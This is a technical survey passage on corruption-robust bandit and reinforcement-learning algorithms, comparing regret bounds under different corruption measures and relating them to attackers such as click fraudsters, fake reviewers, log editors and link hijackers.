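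The upper and lower bounds match in T and C but not necessarily in the other quantities. With one state and one step, the corruption term above is K·C_∞ for K arms, while good bandit algorithms achieve a term of C_∞. The factor SA may therefore be unnecessary when C measures corruption at the worst state-action pair.

### Guessing the budget

To handle an unknown budget, Wei and colleagues run several copies of the known-budget algorithm, each with a different guess. Their method, COBE, works as follows:

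1. The guesses are powers of two, starting near √T. With a million episodes, the smallest is 1,024, followed by 2,048, 4,096 and so on.
2. In each episode the learner picks one copy at random. It uses the copy with the smallest guess slightly more than half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and the one after that an eighth of the time.
3. A copy meets only its share of the corruption. If the total is 4,096, the copy that runs an eighth of the time meets about 512. A quarter of 2,048 is also 512, so all copies can use roughly the same robustness setting.
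4. The learner divides each copy's total reward by the copy's sampling probability, to estimate what it would have earned over all episodes. If a copy falls behind one with a larger guess by more than its regret bound and random fluctuations allow, the learner drops the smallest guess and starts again.

If the true corruption is below the smallest guess, every copy satisfies its regret bound, and with high probability step 4 never triggers a restart. A restart is therefore evidence that the smallest guess was too low.

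Some copies may run with wrong guesses for a while without triggering the test. Suppose C is 3,000. The copies with guesses of 1,024 and 2,048 have no guarantee, but the copy with 4,096 does, and the test keeps the others from falling far behind it. The comparison is imprecise because that copy runs with a probability α of only about √T/C, so its estimated total has a random error of order √(T/α), which is about √(C√T). By the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, this is at most (√T + C)/2, so the comparison does not worsen the rate. The guesses start near √T because starting at 1 would make α about 1/C and the error of order √(CT).

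The final bound matches the bound for a known budget up to logarithmic factors. It requires the adversary to commit to its corruption before the learner draws a copy. An adversary that saw the draw first could use its whole budget when the copy with the largest guess runs. That copy runs rarely and is designed to tolerate only a small share of the total corruption.

When one policy is clearly best, regret can be much smaller than √T. Wei and colleagues also prove a bound of min{1/Δ, √T} + C for an unknown C, where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best policies. Δ is often tiny, because two policies may differ only on a page that few visitors reach. If one visitor in 1,000 reaches it and the total reward is at most 1, Δ is at most 0.001. Then 1/Δ is at least 1,000, so it can't improve on √T in the first million episodes.

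### Linear MDPs: an efficient method for the squared measure

In a linear MDP, rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, so the learner can handle far more states than it could visit. The usual algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step. At each step it uses least squares to fit the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and adds a bonus for unfamiliar state-action pairs.

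Wei and colleagues made this algorithm robust in 2021. Up to factors of H, its regret is

√(d³T) + d·C_sq,∞,

where C_sq,∞ is the squared measure on the worst pair. The square comes from ordinary least squares, as in linear bandits. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and with COBE it does not need to know the budget.

They also found a method with regret linear in the plain sum C_∞. It extends their clipping method for contextual bandits and is computationally inefficient for the same reason. Its regret is about

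H·d^{4.5}√T + H·d⁴·C_∞.

In 2021, an efficient algorithm was available for only one of the two measures, C_sq,∞. The bound in the better measure, C_∞, was of little use in practice even with unlimited computing power, because with ten features its d^{4.5}√T term falls below T only after a billion episodes. Its corruption term can also be larger, even though C_∞ is the smaller measure. If an adversary adds corruption of 1 in each of 100 episodes out of a million, C_∞ is 100 and C_sq,∞ is 10,000, but the corruption term is at least a million for the inefficient method and 100,000 for the efficient one.

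For more general function classes, Wei and colleagues adapted an algorithm called GOLF and obtained a regret bound of √T + C_sq,∞, but the method is still inefficient even with the squared measure. They left open whether the plain sum could replace the squared measure for these classes.

### Uncertainty weighting in MDPs

Ye and colleagues (2023) removed this trade-off by carrying over the weighted regression of He and colleagues, which gives less weight to observations of unfamiliar actions. Their algorithm applies the weights at every step of the backward pass. For linear MDPs its regret is

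H·√(d³T) + H·d·ζ,

where ζ is the change in the Bellman operator on the pairs the learner visits, with a separate budget of ζ for each step. The bound holds even if the adversary sees the state and action first. The learner must know ζ. The method is efficient whenever the weighted regression problems are.

The two terms are equal when ζ is √(dT), whatever the value of H. With ten features and a million episodes, this is about 3,200. When ζ is smaller, most of the regret bound comes from ordinary learning.

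The first term is larger than in linear bandits by a factor of √d. In a bandit, the regression target is an observed reward, but in an MDP it includes the learner's own estimate of the next state's value, which depends on the same data. The proof must therefore cover every value function the learner might have estimated, and in linear MDPs the logarithm of their number is about d² instead of d. The corruption term does not have this extra factor.

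The method also covers nonlinear functions, with the **eluder dimension** replacing d in the bound. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of points in which, at each new point, two functions in the class can still differ noticeably even though they nearly agree on all previous points. It is about d for linear functions of d features and about d² for quadratic functions. With ten features, each unit of corruption can therefore add about 100 to the bound at each step for quadratic functions, compared with 10 for linear ones.

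Bounding the sum of uncertainties also requires a new argument for general function classes. Dividing a linear function by a constant gives another linear function, so weighted data behave like ordinary data with shorter feature vectors, but other classes lack this property. Ye and colleagues (2023) instead sort the observations into groups with similar uncertainty, so that the weights within each group are nearly equal and almost cancel.

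If ζ is unknown, the learner can use a guess of about √T, with the same trade-off as in linear bandits. Against an adversary that commits first, the learner can use COBE to guess the unknown budget, which gives an efficient algorithm with regret H·d^{1.5}√T + H·d·C_∞. This improves both terms of the regret bound for the inefficient method from 2021.

### Learning a model of the transitions

Value-based methods such as LSVI-UCB assume that the function class contains the target of each regression, which is a strong condition called Bellman completeness. A learner that estimates the transition probabilities themselves can do without it. Ye and colleagues (2024) keep a set of models under which the observed transitions are reasonably likely, with less weight on uncertain observations, and act on the most optimistic one. They assume known rewards, a known corruption budget and a finite set ℳ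 of possible models. For linear MDPs their bound is

H·log B·√(dT log|ℳ|) + H·d·C_ratio,

where B limits how far any model's transition probabilities can differ from the true ones, as a ratio. In general, a version of the eluder dimension based on total variation replaces d. The learner has to search the set of models in every episode, which is feasible for a short list but not for a rich class.

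C_ratio is at least twice the total variation on every visited pair, so an upper bound in C_ratio is weaker than the same bound in ζ. For example, when an adversary doubles the probability of a rare page from 0.01 to 0.02, the corruption term in the 2023 bound is 100 times smaller than the one in the C_ratio bound.

For lower bounds the relation is reversed. Ye and colleagues (2024) construct linear MDPs in which every learner, even one that knows the budget, has an expected regret of at least

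(H − 2)(d − 1)·C_ratio/64,

provided that T is at least of order dH·C_ratio + H². An adversary that stays within this budget also has ζ of at most C_ratio/2. The same construction therefore shows that the term H·d·ζ from 2023 is the best possible order. The constants leave some room. For H = 10, d = 10 and C_ratio = 100, the lower bound is about 110, while H·d·C_ratio is 10,000.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

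In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives n recorded episodes and must choose a policy without collecting more data. Instead of regret, the measure of success is the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best one. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study an adversary that tampers with rewards and next states while someone else collects the data. For linear MDPs with data that cover all feature directions well, and a known ζ, the gap is at most of order

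H·d^{3/2}/√n + d·ζ/n.

They also prove a lower bound of order dζ/n. The corruption term has no factor of H only because ζ here sums the corruption over all steps. Dividing the online term H·d·ζ by the number of episodes gives the same quantity under the other definition of ζ.

With a million episodes, ten features, five steps and ζ = 1,000, the two terms are about 0.16 and 0.01. An earlier result by Zhang and colleagues covers data that an adversary corrupts after collection. Its corruption term, d√(ζ/n), would be about 0.32, nearly a third of the maximum total reward of 1.

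The learner here is pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts a margin for uncertainty from its estimates, because it cannot collect new data to check the ones that look promising. The weights are harder to compute than in the online setting, where each weight depends only on earlier observations. In a fixed dataset, the uncertainty of each observation depends on the weights of all the others. The algorithm starts with all weights at 1 and recomputes them until none of the squared divisors in the regression grows by more than a factor of two. This process ends because the divisors can only rise and are bounded.

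A practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten neural networks. The researchers tested it on three simulated robots under four kinds of corruption, with ten random seeds each. Its average score was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same algorithm without weights. About two thirds of this improvement came from the Halfcheetah robot, and the gains on the Hopper robot were between 15% and 36%. The researchers tuned the weighting parameter in the experiments instead of deriving it from ζ. They leave open how an offline learner could, in theory, adapt to an unknown budget.

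### When losses are adversarial as well

All the bounds so far compare the learner with the best policy in an uncorrupted process. Jin and colleagues instead let the adversary fix arbitrary losses and transition kernels for every episode in advance, and compare the learner with the best fixed policy on the processes it actually encounters. Their bound is √T + C^P, again omitting factors of S, A and H. It doesn't increase even if the losses change completely in every episode.

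The linear dependence on C^P comes from the loss estimates, in which the learner divides each observed loss by u_t(s), its upper bound on the probability of reaching state s. Corruption can shift the true probability by up to C_t^P, the corruption of that episode. The estimated loss of the best policy can then be wrong by

Σ_t Σ_s q*(s)·C_t^P/u_t(s),

where q*(s) is the best policy's probability of visiting s. If the best policy visits a state half the time and the learner only once in 1,000 episodes, each unit of corruption counts 500 times.

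Jin and colleagues add a bonus for rarely visited states, which in effect replaces q*(s) in this sum with the learner's own visiting probability. That probability is at most u_t(s), so each state contributes at most C_t^P, and the total is at most S·C^P.

The ideal bonus would depend on C_t^P, which the learner does not know, so the learner sets the bonus as if the adversary had used its budget as quickly as possible. An episode of H steps has corruption of at most 2H, so a budget of C^P allows about C^P/(2H) fully corrupted episodes. For each state, and for each range of u_t(s) within a factor of two, the learner adds a bonus of 4H/u_t(s) in the first C^P/(2H) episodes where u_t(s) falls in that range, and none later. The bonus may be too small or too large in any one episode, but it is large enough in total. Another procedure, similar in purpose to COBE but able to handle adversarial losses,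 removes the need to know C^P.

Such a bound guarantees nothing if the kernel changes substantially in every episode. Suppose a link leads to one page in odd episodes and to another in even ones. The best reference kernel sends half the readers to each page, so it is at an ℓ1 distance of 1 from the true kernel in every episode, and C^P is T. Every step has at least one state, so S is at least H, and S·C^P is at least HT, which is the most any learner can lose.

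### Transitions that may change in every episode

Wang and colleagues (2026) drop the corruption budget and ask what a learner can achieve if every kernel is adversarial. They compare the learner with policies that may use the whole history of the episode instead of only the current state. This memory can help only when the kernel changes, because early events may then reveal which kernel is in force. In an example with five episodes that alternate between two kernels, the best policy without memory has an average loss of 2/5, while the best policy with memory has zero loss.

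The best possible regret against these policies is of order

min{T, √((SA)^H · T)},

where S and A now count the states and actions available at each step. This is the rate for unrelated arms, √(KT), with (SA)^H in place of K, and (SA)^H is roughly the number of different paths an episode can take.

The algorithm keeps an estimate for each path. A path's probability is the product of the learner's probabilities of choosing the actions and the environment's probabilities of the transitions. The learner knows the first factor and divides the observed loss by it, so the estimate is, on average, the path's loss multiplied by the unknown second factor. A changed transition kernel then has the same effect as a changed loss, which follow-the-regularised-leader can handle, and the learner never has to estimate a transition probability.

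The rate quickly becomes useless as H grows. With SA = 10 and a million episodes, √((SA)^H · T) is about 32,000 for H = 3 and 100,000 for H = 4. For H = 6 it equals T. The matching lower bound applies when T exceeds 4(SA)^H log T. Its constant is 1/128, so for H = 3 the lower bound is only about 250. The algorithm's memory and computing time also grow exponentially with H.

For short episodes, the new rate can still be better than √T + C^P. In the example with H = 3, it is smaller once C^P exceeds about 32,000, or 0.03 per episode, if we ignore all other factors. The new guarantee also uses a stronger benchmark, because Jin and colleagues compare their learner only with policies that have no memory.

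The problem is hard partly because the learner sees only one path through each kernel. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that if it could see the full kernel after each episode, its regret against memoryless policies would not have to be exponential in H. If it could also see the losses of all states and actions, the best possible regret would be of order √(H³ST log A), which is about 27,000 with S = 5, A = 2, H = 6 and a million episodes. Computation would still be a problem, because Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that achieving sublinear regret against adversarial kernels is computationally hard.

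The main results of Schlisselberg and colleagues (2026) concern episodes in which only Λ steps have adversarial transitions, as in their example of the faulty router. If the steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the main term of the regret is

H·√(T · S^{Λ+2} · A^{Λ+1}).

The theorem has a factor of S^{Λ+2}, while the abstract has S^{Λ+1}. If the adversarial steps are scattered, the theorem's factor becomes S^{2Λ+1}. If they are consecutive and regret is measured against policies without memory, an inefficient algorithm reduces the factor to S³.

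An ordinary algorithm tracks how often a policy reaches each state, but an adversarial step makes this frequency change from episode to episode. The paper's algorithm splits the frequency into two parts. One is the probability of reaching a state if the router forwards the traffic to a particular neighbour, which stays the same in every episode. The other is the probability that the router does so, which the learner treats as part of the changing loss. The algorithm needs separate statistics for every combination of state, action and next state across the adversarial steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with Λ.

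With S = 5 states, A = 2 actions, a horizon of H = 6, a million episodes and one adversarial step, the main term of the regret bound is about 134,000. Lower-order terms in S and A add about 265,000, mostly because of factors of H. The total is roughly 400,000, while the largest possible loss is six million. In the same problem, C^P could be proportional to T, and the rate for fully adversarial kernels would equal T.

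A learner that does not know which steps are adversarial can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of adversarial steps. With ten steps, two of them adversarial, there are 45 such sets. Running these copies adds a term of order T^{2/3} to the regret bound, or about 10,000 for a million episodes. Schlisselberg and colleagues think this term is larger than necessary.

### The bounds side by side

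The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Bounds that show only T and a corruption measure also omit factors of S, A, d and H.

| Setting | Source | Measure | Rate | Efficient? | Must the learner know the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Lykouris and colleagues | corrupted episodes | C√T + C² | yes | no |
| Tabular, adversary sees actions | Chen, Du and Jamieson | reward change and ℓ1 distance, worst pair | √T + (C^p + C^r)² | no | no |
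| Tabular | Wei and colleagues | Bellman operator, worst pair | √T + C_∞ | yes | no |
| Linear MDP | Wei and colleagues | squared, worst pair | √(d³T) + d·C_sq,∞ | yes | no |
| Linear MDP | Wei and colleagues | Bellman operator, worst pair | H·d^{4.5}√T + H·d⁴·C_∞ | no | no |
| Linear MDP | Ye and colleagues (2023) | Bellman operator, visited pairs | H√(d³T) + H·d·ζ | yes | yes, unless the adversary commits first |
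| Linear MDP, known rewards | Ye and colleagues (2024) | probability ratio, visited pairs | H√(dT log∣ℳ∣) + H·d·C_ratio | only for small sets of models | yes |
| Linear MDP, n recorded episodes | Ye and colleagues | Bellman operator, recorded pairs, summed over steps | H·d^{3/2}/√n + d·ζ/n | yes, if the regressions are | yes |
| Tabular, adversarial losses | Jin and colleagues | ℓ1 distance from the best reference kernel | √T + C^P | yes | no |
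| Tabular, Λ consecutive adversarial steps | Schlisselberg and colleagues | number of adversarial steps | H√(T·S^{Λ+2}·A^{Λ+1}) | only for small Λ | yes, including which steps; otherwise add T^{2/3} |
| Tabular, all kernels adversarial | Wang and colleagues | none | min{T, √((SA)^H·T)} | no | no budget |

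## Which measures fit plausible attackers

A regret bound holds only against adversaries who stay within the stated budget. Whether a budget is realistic depends on what an attacker can change, whether it acts before or after the learner chooses, and what limits it in practice. For example, a click fraudster is limited by the number of fake visitors it can produce, while an intruder with access to the database may be limited only by the need to avoid detection.

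### Click fraud on the item shown

A fake visitor loads a page, sees which advertisement the site has chosen, and either clicks or leaves. Chosen-action corruption, C, fits this attacker because the visitor acts after the learner and affects the feedback only for the advertisement shown. Fake visitors cannot change what genuine visitors do, so C is at most the number of fake visits.

C can be much smaller than that number. Suppose advertisement A has a click rate of 5% and B has 4%, and a fraudster wants them to look equal after 10,000 recorded showings each. If its bots view A without clicking, they must make up 2,000 of A's showings to lower its recorded click rate to 4%. Each of those records is too low by 0.05 on average, so the total corruption is 100. If the bots click on B instead, about 104 clicks are enough, and each of those records is too high by 0.96 on average, so the total is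 again 100. Moving an average of 10,000 records by 0.01 always takes 100 units of corruption, whether the fraudster needs 2,000 visits or 104.

Over a long run, however, raising B's rewards takes more total corruption than lowering the other arms' rewards. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker who raises the rewards of the arm it prefers has to change them in nearly every round, because the learner then plays that arm nearly every time. An attacker who lowers the other arms' rewards has to act only when the learner still tries one of those arms.

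### What it costs to mislead an unprotected learner

Jun and colleagues study an attacker who sits between the learner and its data, sees the chosen arm and its reward, and may change the reward by any amount. They measure total corruption by the chosen-action sum, whereas Lykouris and colleagues use the worst-action sum. The attacker can make two standard algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB, play a bad arm almost always with total corruption that grows only like log T.

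In a simulation with two arms and 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy played the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner plays the better arm, so it changed at most about six rewards. Over ten million rounds, UCB played the worse arm in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) shows that an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can still mislead it with corruption of order log T, provided its regret is of order log T. This agrees with the lower bound of Bogunovic and colleagues for linear bandits, by which an algorithm with regret R on clean data can fail under corruption of about 2R. If a learner sets its corruption budget to √T, then over a million rounds the attacker needs total corruption above 1,000 before the guarantee fails,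 whereas log T is about 14.

Algorithms designed for adversarial rewards are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) gives an attack on them and proves that an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm cannot succeed with a lower order of total corruption.

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) used the same chosen-action cost in experiments with four algorithms, each run for a million rounds. On 40 synthetic problems, the more flexible attack made every algorithm choose the target arm more than 99.4% of the time on average. On two datasets of joke and film ratings, the average was above 94% for all the reward attacks, and the worst case was 77%.

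For kernelized bandits, *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2022) divides the chosen-action sum by the function's range, the difference between its highest and lowest values. On most of the test functions, at least one attack steered GP-UCB to a target region with a normalized sum of about 1 or less over 100 or 250 samples. A sum of 1 over 100 samples is an average change of 1% of the range per sample. The attack was harder when the function kept rising beyond the edge of the target region, because the attacker had to hide better points right next to the target.

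These figures apply to unprotected learners. In Bogunovic and colleagues' tests on a simulated robot-pushing task, their phased elimination algorithm withstood two attacks that severely degraded GP-UCB.

### Fake ratings and fabricated records

The worst-action sum, C_∞, suits an attacker who commits in advance, such as someone who leaves bad reviews for a rival restaurant without knowing when a recommender will next show it. Li and colleagues give fake reviews as a motivation for using this measure.

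The sum does not match the attacker's expenses, though. If the reviews put off one visitor in 100, they add 0.01 to C_∞ in every round while they stay up. Over a million rounds they add 10,000, although the rival posted them only once. With ten features, √d·C_∞ is about 31,600, or 3% of T. Because the error is the same in every round, uniform misspecification describes it equally well. One could also argue that nothing is corrupted here, since genuine visitors do click less often.

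Many systems also use ratings directly as data. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can add fake records for any arm but cannot alter real ones. The fake rewards must lie in the permitted range, such as one to five stars. The paper measures the attack by both the number of fake records and the summed distance between each fake reward and the arm's true mean. Against UCB, both grow like log T. Limiting rewards to a plausible range therefore prevents huge single changes but does not make a standard algorithm safe.

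The attack was tested on ten films with like-or-dislike ratings, with the least popular film as the target. After a million rounds, UCB had chosen the target 99.68% of the time, even when the attacker could add at most ten records per batch and had to wait between batches. When the same number of fake records arrived at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02% of the time. The count and the sum were the same in both cases, so the damage can't be predicted from either.

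None of the standard measures covers injected records without modification. Each measures corruption on actions the learner played or could have played in a round, whereas the injector adds records of its own. For unrelated arms, the usual extra margin of C/n is easy to adapt by letting n be the number of an arm's records, including fakes, and C the total deviation of the fakes. The weighted regression of He and colleagues should also work, because its bound on the corruption error does not depend on who chose the actions. Phased elimination, by contrast, relies on a planned distribution of plays, which injected records would disrupt.

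A site can avoid much of this problem by discarding ratings for items it did not show to that user. The injector must then wait for the item to appear, as a click fraudster does. Genuine unsolicited ratings also help because they dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues note that if such ratings keep arriving at a steady rate, the attack may need a budget proportional to T. They study only learners that accept every record unchecked.

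### Edited logs and squared budgets

Some sites collect clicks during the day and update their algorithm at night. Before the update, an intruder can edit the day's rewards, knowing all the actions and outcomes. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) showed that slight edits of this kind can make a contextual bandit choose a particular arm for a particular user. The log records rewards only for actions the learner played, so the chosen-action sum is again the natural measure.

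Liu and Shroff nevertheless measure the size of this intruder's edits by their Euclidean norm, ‖c‖₂, which is C_sq divided by √T. They say they chose this norm for simplicity and that their results extend to others. They ran 1,000 trials, each with five arms and 1,000 logged rounds, and every attack succeeded. The norm of the edits was less than 10% of the norm of the original rewards for ε-greedy, less than 5% for Thompson sampling and less than 2% for UCB.

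A squared budget could describe an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the defender knows the true mean of every reward, and the edits c do not depend on the noise. The best possible test then separates an edited log from a clean one by ‖c‖₂/σ standard deviations. With σ = 1, an attacker who changes 10,000 rewards by 0.01 each produces a separation of one standard deviation, which is easy to miss. Changing 100 rewards by 1 each gives the same total change but a separation of ten standard deviations.

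Such an intruder cannot do much harm to a learner that accounts for it. The corruption term √d·C_sq equals √(dT)·‖c‖₂. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and a norm of 2, this is about 630, which is less than the ordinary d√T term of 1,000.

But defenders rarely know the true means. Garcelon and colleagues describe an attack that replaces the rewards of all non-target arms with plausible low ones from the first round on. They consider it hard to detect without prior knowledge of the problem, and its squared total can be large. The argument also fails for clicks, because an intruder cannot change a click by 0.01. Squared budgets therefore fit most attackers less well than they fit natural model error, which is spread over nearly every round.

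### Faulty sensors and flipped labels

For a broken sensor, the number of bad readings is the natural measure. Ezzerg and colleagues give malfunctioning sensors and contaminated petri dishes as examples. If the learner knows the range of genuine readings, it can clip every reading to that range, so a limit on the number of bad readings also limits the total size of the corruption.

A count still allows for the worst possible timing, and a sensor does not time its failures. Suppose that each reading fails with probability η, whatever the setting, and that failed readings average m. The expected reading at x is then

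(1 − η)f(x) + ηm.

The best setting stays the best, and the gaps between settings shrink only to 1 − η times their original size. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, about 100 readings fail, far more than the T^{1/4} = 10 that the guarantee of Ezzerg and colleagues allows, up to constants. If the failed readings have moderate variance, a learner that averages enough observations will still find the best setting.

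For flipped preference labels, the count and the sum are equal. Suppose readers say which of two headlines they prefer, and the system records 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Each flip changes the record by 1, so N flips give C = N and C_sq = √(TN). Squaring adds no information about the size of the flips because they are all the same size.

The number of corruptions matches their total size only if we count flipped labels rather than comparisons with altered probabilities. A dishonest reader might shift the probability of each answer by 0.01 in all 10,000 comparisons. This would take about 100 flipped labels, and the expected changes also add up to 100, but all 10,000 comparisons would have altered probabilities.

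Existing methods apply most directly if the learner compares every headline with the same reference headline and the probability that a reader prefers the new headline is linear in its features. The labels are then ordinary rewards in a linear bandit, and He and colleagues' bound is d√T + d·N when the number of flips is at most a known N. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* cites a 2025 extension of their uncertainty weighting to dueling bandits, where the learner chooses both options.

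### Altered contexts, actions and transitions

Malware on a user's device can change cookies, which changes the features the site receives. Garcelon and colleagues measure this attack by the distance between the true context x and the false one x̃. In one experiment the attacker controlled one user out of 100. LinUCB chose the target arm for that user 88% of the time on synthetic data and more than 99.9% on the two rating datasets, compared with less than 0.4% without the attack. The total distance grew in proportion to T, because the attacker had to alter the context at each visit.

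Such changes can be converted into reward corruption, although no reward measure counts them directly. If the parameter vectors have length at most S, the reward differs from what the false context predicts by at most S·‖x − x̃‖. Computing the learner's regret with the true context instead of the false one adds at most twice that amount in each round. A regret bound in C therefore applies with C = S·Σ_t ‖x_t − x̃_t‖, provided the false contexts stay within the range the algorithm assumes.

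An attacker may also replace the action, so that the site picks one article and the visitor sees another. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits (2020)* studies an attacker who does this as rarely as possible. Each swap shifts the mean reward by the difference between the two arms' means, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most the number of swaps.

In a Markov decision process, an attacker who hijacks a link changes the transition. Total variation distance (TV) and the number of redirected visitors both fit this attacker. The density ratio fits only an attacker who shifts the odds among existing outcomes, for instance by biasing a system that already sends visitors to one of several pages.

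Redirecting readers can take far less corruption than faking rewards. Suppose link A leads to 100 pages that earn 1 each, link B is worth 99.5, and the learner has tried A 100 times. If an attacker sends one of those readers to a dead end, A's average falls to 99 and B looks better. The total TV corruption is 1. To get the same result by changing rewards, the attacker would have to remove 100 units. Wei and colleagues divide rewards by the length of the visit, which makes both totals 1.

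None of these measures is a good fit for an attacker who permanently controls one step. Schlisselberg and colleagues instead count the adversarial steps, as in their example of the faulty router.

### Worst-case measures or finer ones

A worst-case measure doesn't depend on predicting how the attacker will behave, and the film experiment shows why such predictions are risky. A defender who tested UCB only against fake ratings at random times would have seen the target chosen in 0.02% of rounds and might have concluded that the system was safe, even though the same number of fake ratings at better-chosen times let the attacker take it over.

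But a worst-case bound may include changes nobody made. It treats the randomly failing sensor as an opponent and counts corruption of items that no visitor sees. A learner with a large corruption budget also explores more, so preparing for an unrealistic attack lowers its reward even if the attack never happens.

A finer measure is safest when it relies on something the attacker cannot do. A click fraudster cannot change genuine clicks, and a sensor that does not receive the setting cannot respond to it. Assuming that an attacker will spread its changes evenly is riskier, because the attacker can concentrate them whenever that works better. Garcelon and colleagues doubt that an attacker could often intercept every reward, because authentication and encryption usually protect the channel. A site that can rely on such protection has good reason to use a smaller budget.

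### Can a defender estimate the budget?

The learner cannot find an upper limit on C from the feedback alone. In the two-arm argument of Bogunovic and colleagues, it sees the same rewards whether an arm is truly bad or an attacker is hiding a good one. At most, the learner can detect that some corruption has occurred, for example from impossible values or from a difference between an arm's old and new averages, which Garcelon and colleagues suggest monitoring. An attack that is steady from the start produces no such difference.

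A site can do better by auditing m past rounds, chosen at random, against a source the attacker cannot reach, such as payment records. If all m records are correct, the site can be 95% confident that at most about 3/m of all rounds are corrupted. With a million rounds, 300 correct records limit the number of corrupted rounds to about 10,000, and 3,000 limit it to about 1,000, which is √T. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same limits apply to C. If the audit finds errors, the site can estimate C and C_sq from their average size and average square.

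C_∞ is harder to estimate, because the audit cannot show what the feedback would have been on items the site did not show. If the attacker commits first and the site knows its own sampling probabilities, the site can estimate each item's total corruption by giving more weight to rarely shown items. C_∞ lies between the largest of these totals and their sum. With ten items, the sum can be ten times the largest total. However, C_∞ is also the measure that the site does not need to estimate if it uses a model selection method such as COBE.

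For transitions, a site can audit the number of redirected readers in the same way. Estimating density ratios takes much more data. If a link normally leads to a particular page once in 1,000 visits, the site needs many thousands of visits to tell whether that probability has doubled.

All such estimates describe the past, whereas most algorithms need the budget in advance. An attacker may begin the day after the audit.

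### Attackers and guarantees

The bounds in d are for linear problems and omit logarithmic factors.

| Attacker or fault | Measure | Guarantee available |
|---|---|---|
| Click fraud on the item shown | chosen-action | d√T + d·C for a known budget |
| Reviews posted before the choice | worst-action, or uniform misspecification if the effect is constant | d√T + √d·C_∞ for fixed actions, even with an unknown budget |
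| Fabricated records | none as defined; summed deviation of the fakes | wider margins for unrelated arms, if the learner knows a limit on the sum |
| Intruder who edits logged rewards | chosen-action; squared if it must hide among small errors | d·C or √d·C_sq as the corruption term, for a known budget |
| Sensor with errors of any size | count | sublinear regret for a small known count; linear in the count after clipping |
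| Flipped preference labels | count, which equals the chosen-action sum | linear in the number of flips, for a known limit |
| Altered context | none directly; convert to chosen-action | d·C after conversion |
| Hijacked links | TV or number of redirected readers | linear in the corruption; the budget may be unknown if the attacker commits first |
| Shifted odds among existing outcomes | TV or density ratio | linear in the corruption, for a known budget |
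| Permanent control of certain steps | none; number of adversarial steps | order √T, with a factor exponential in the number of steps |
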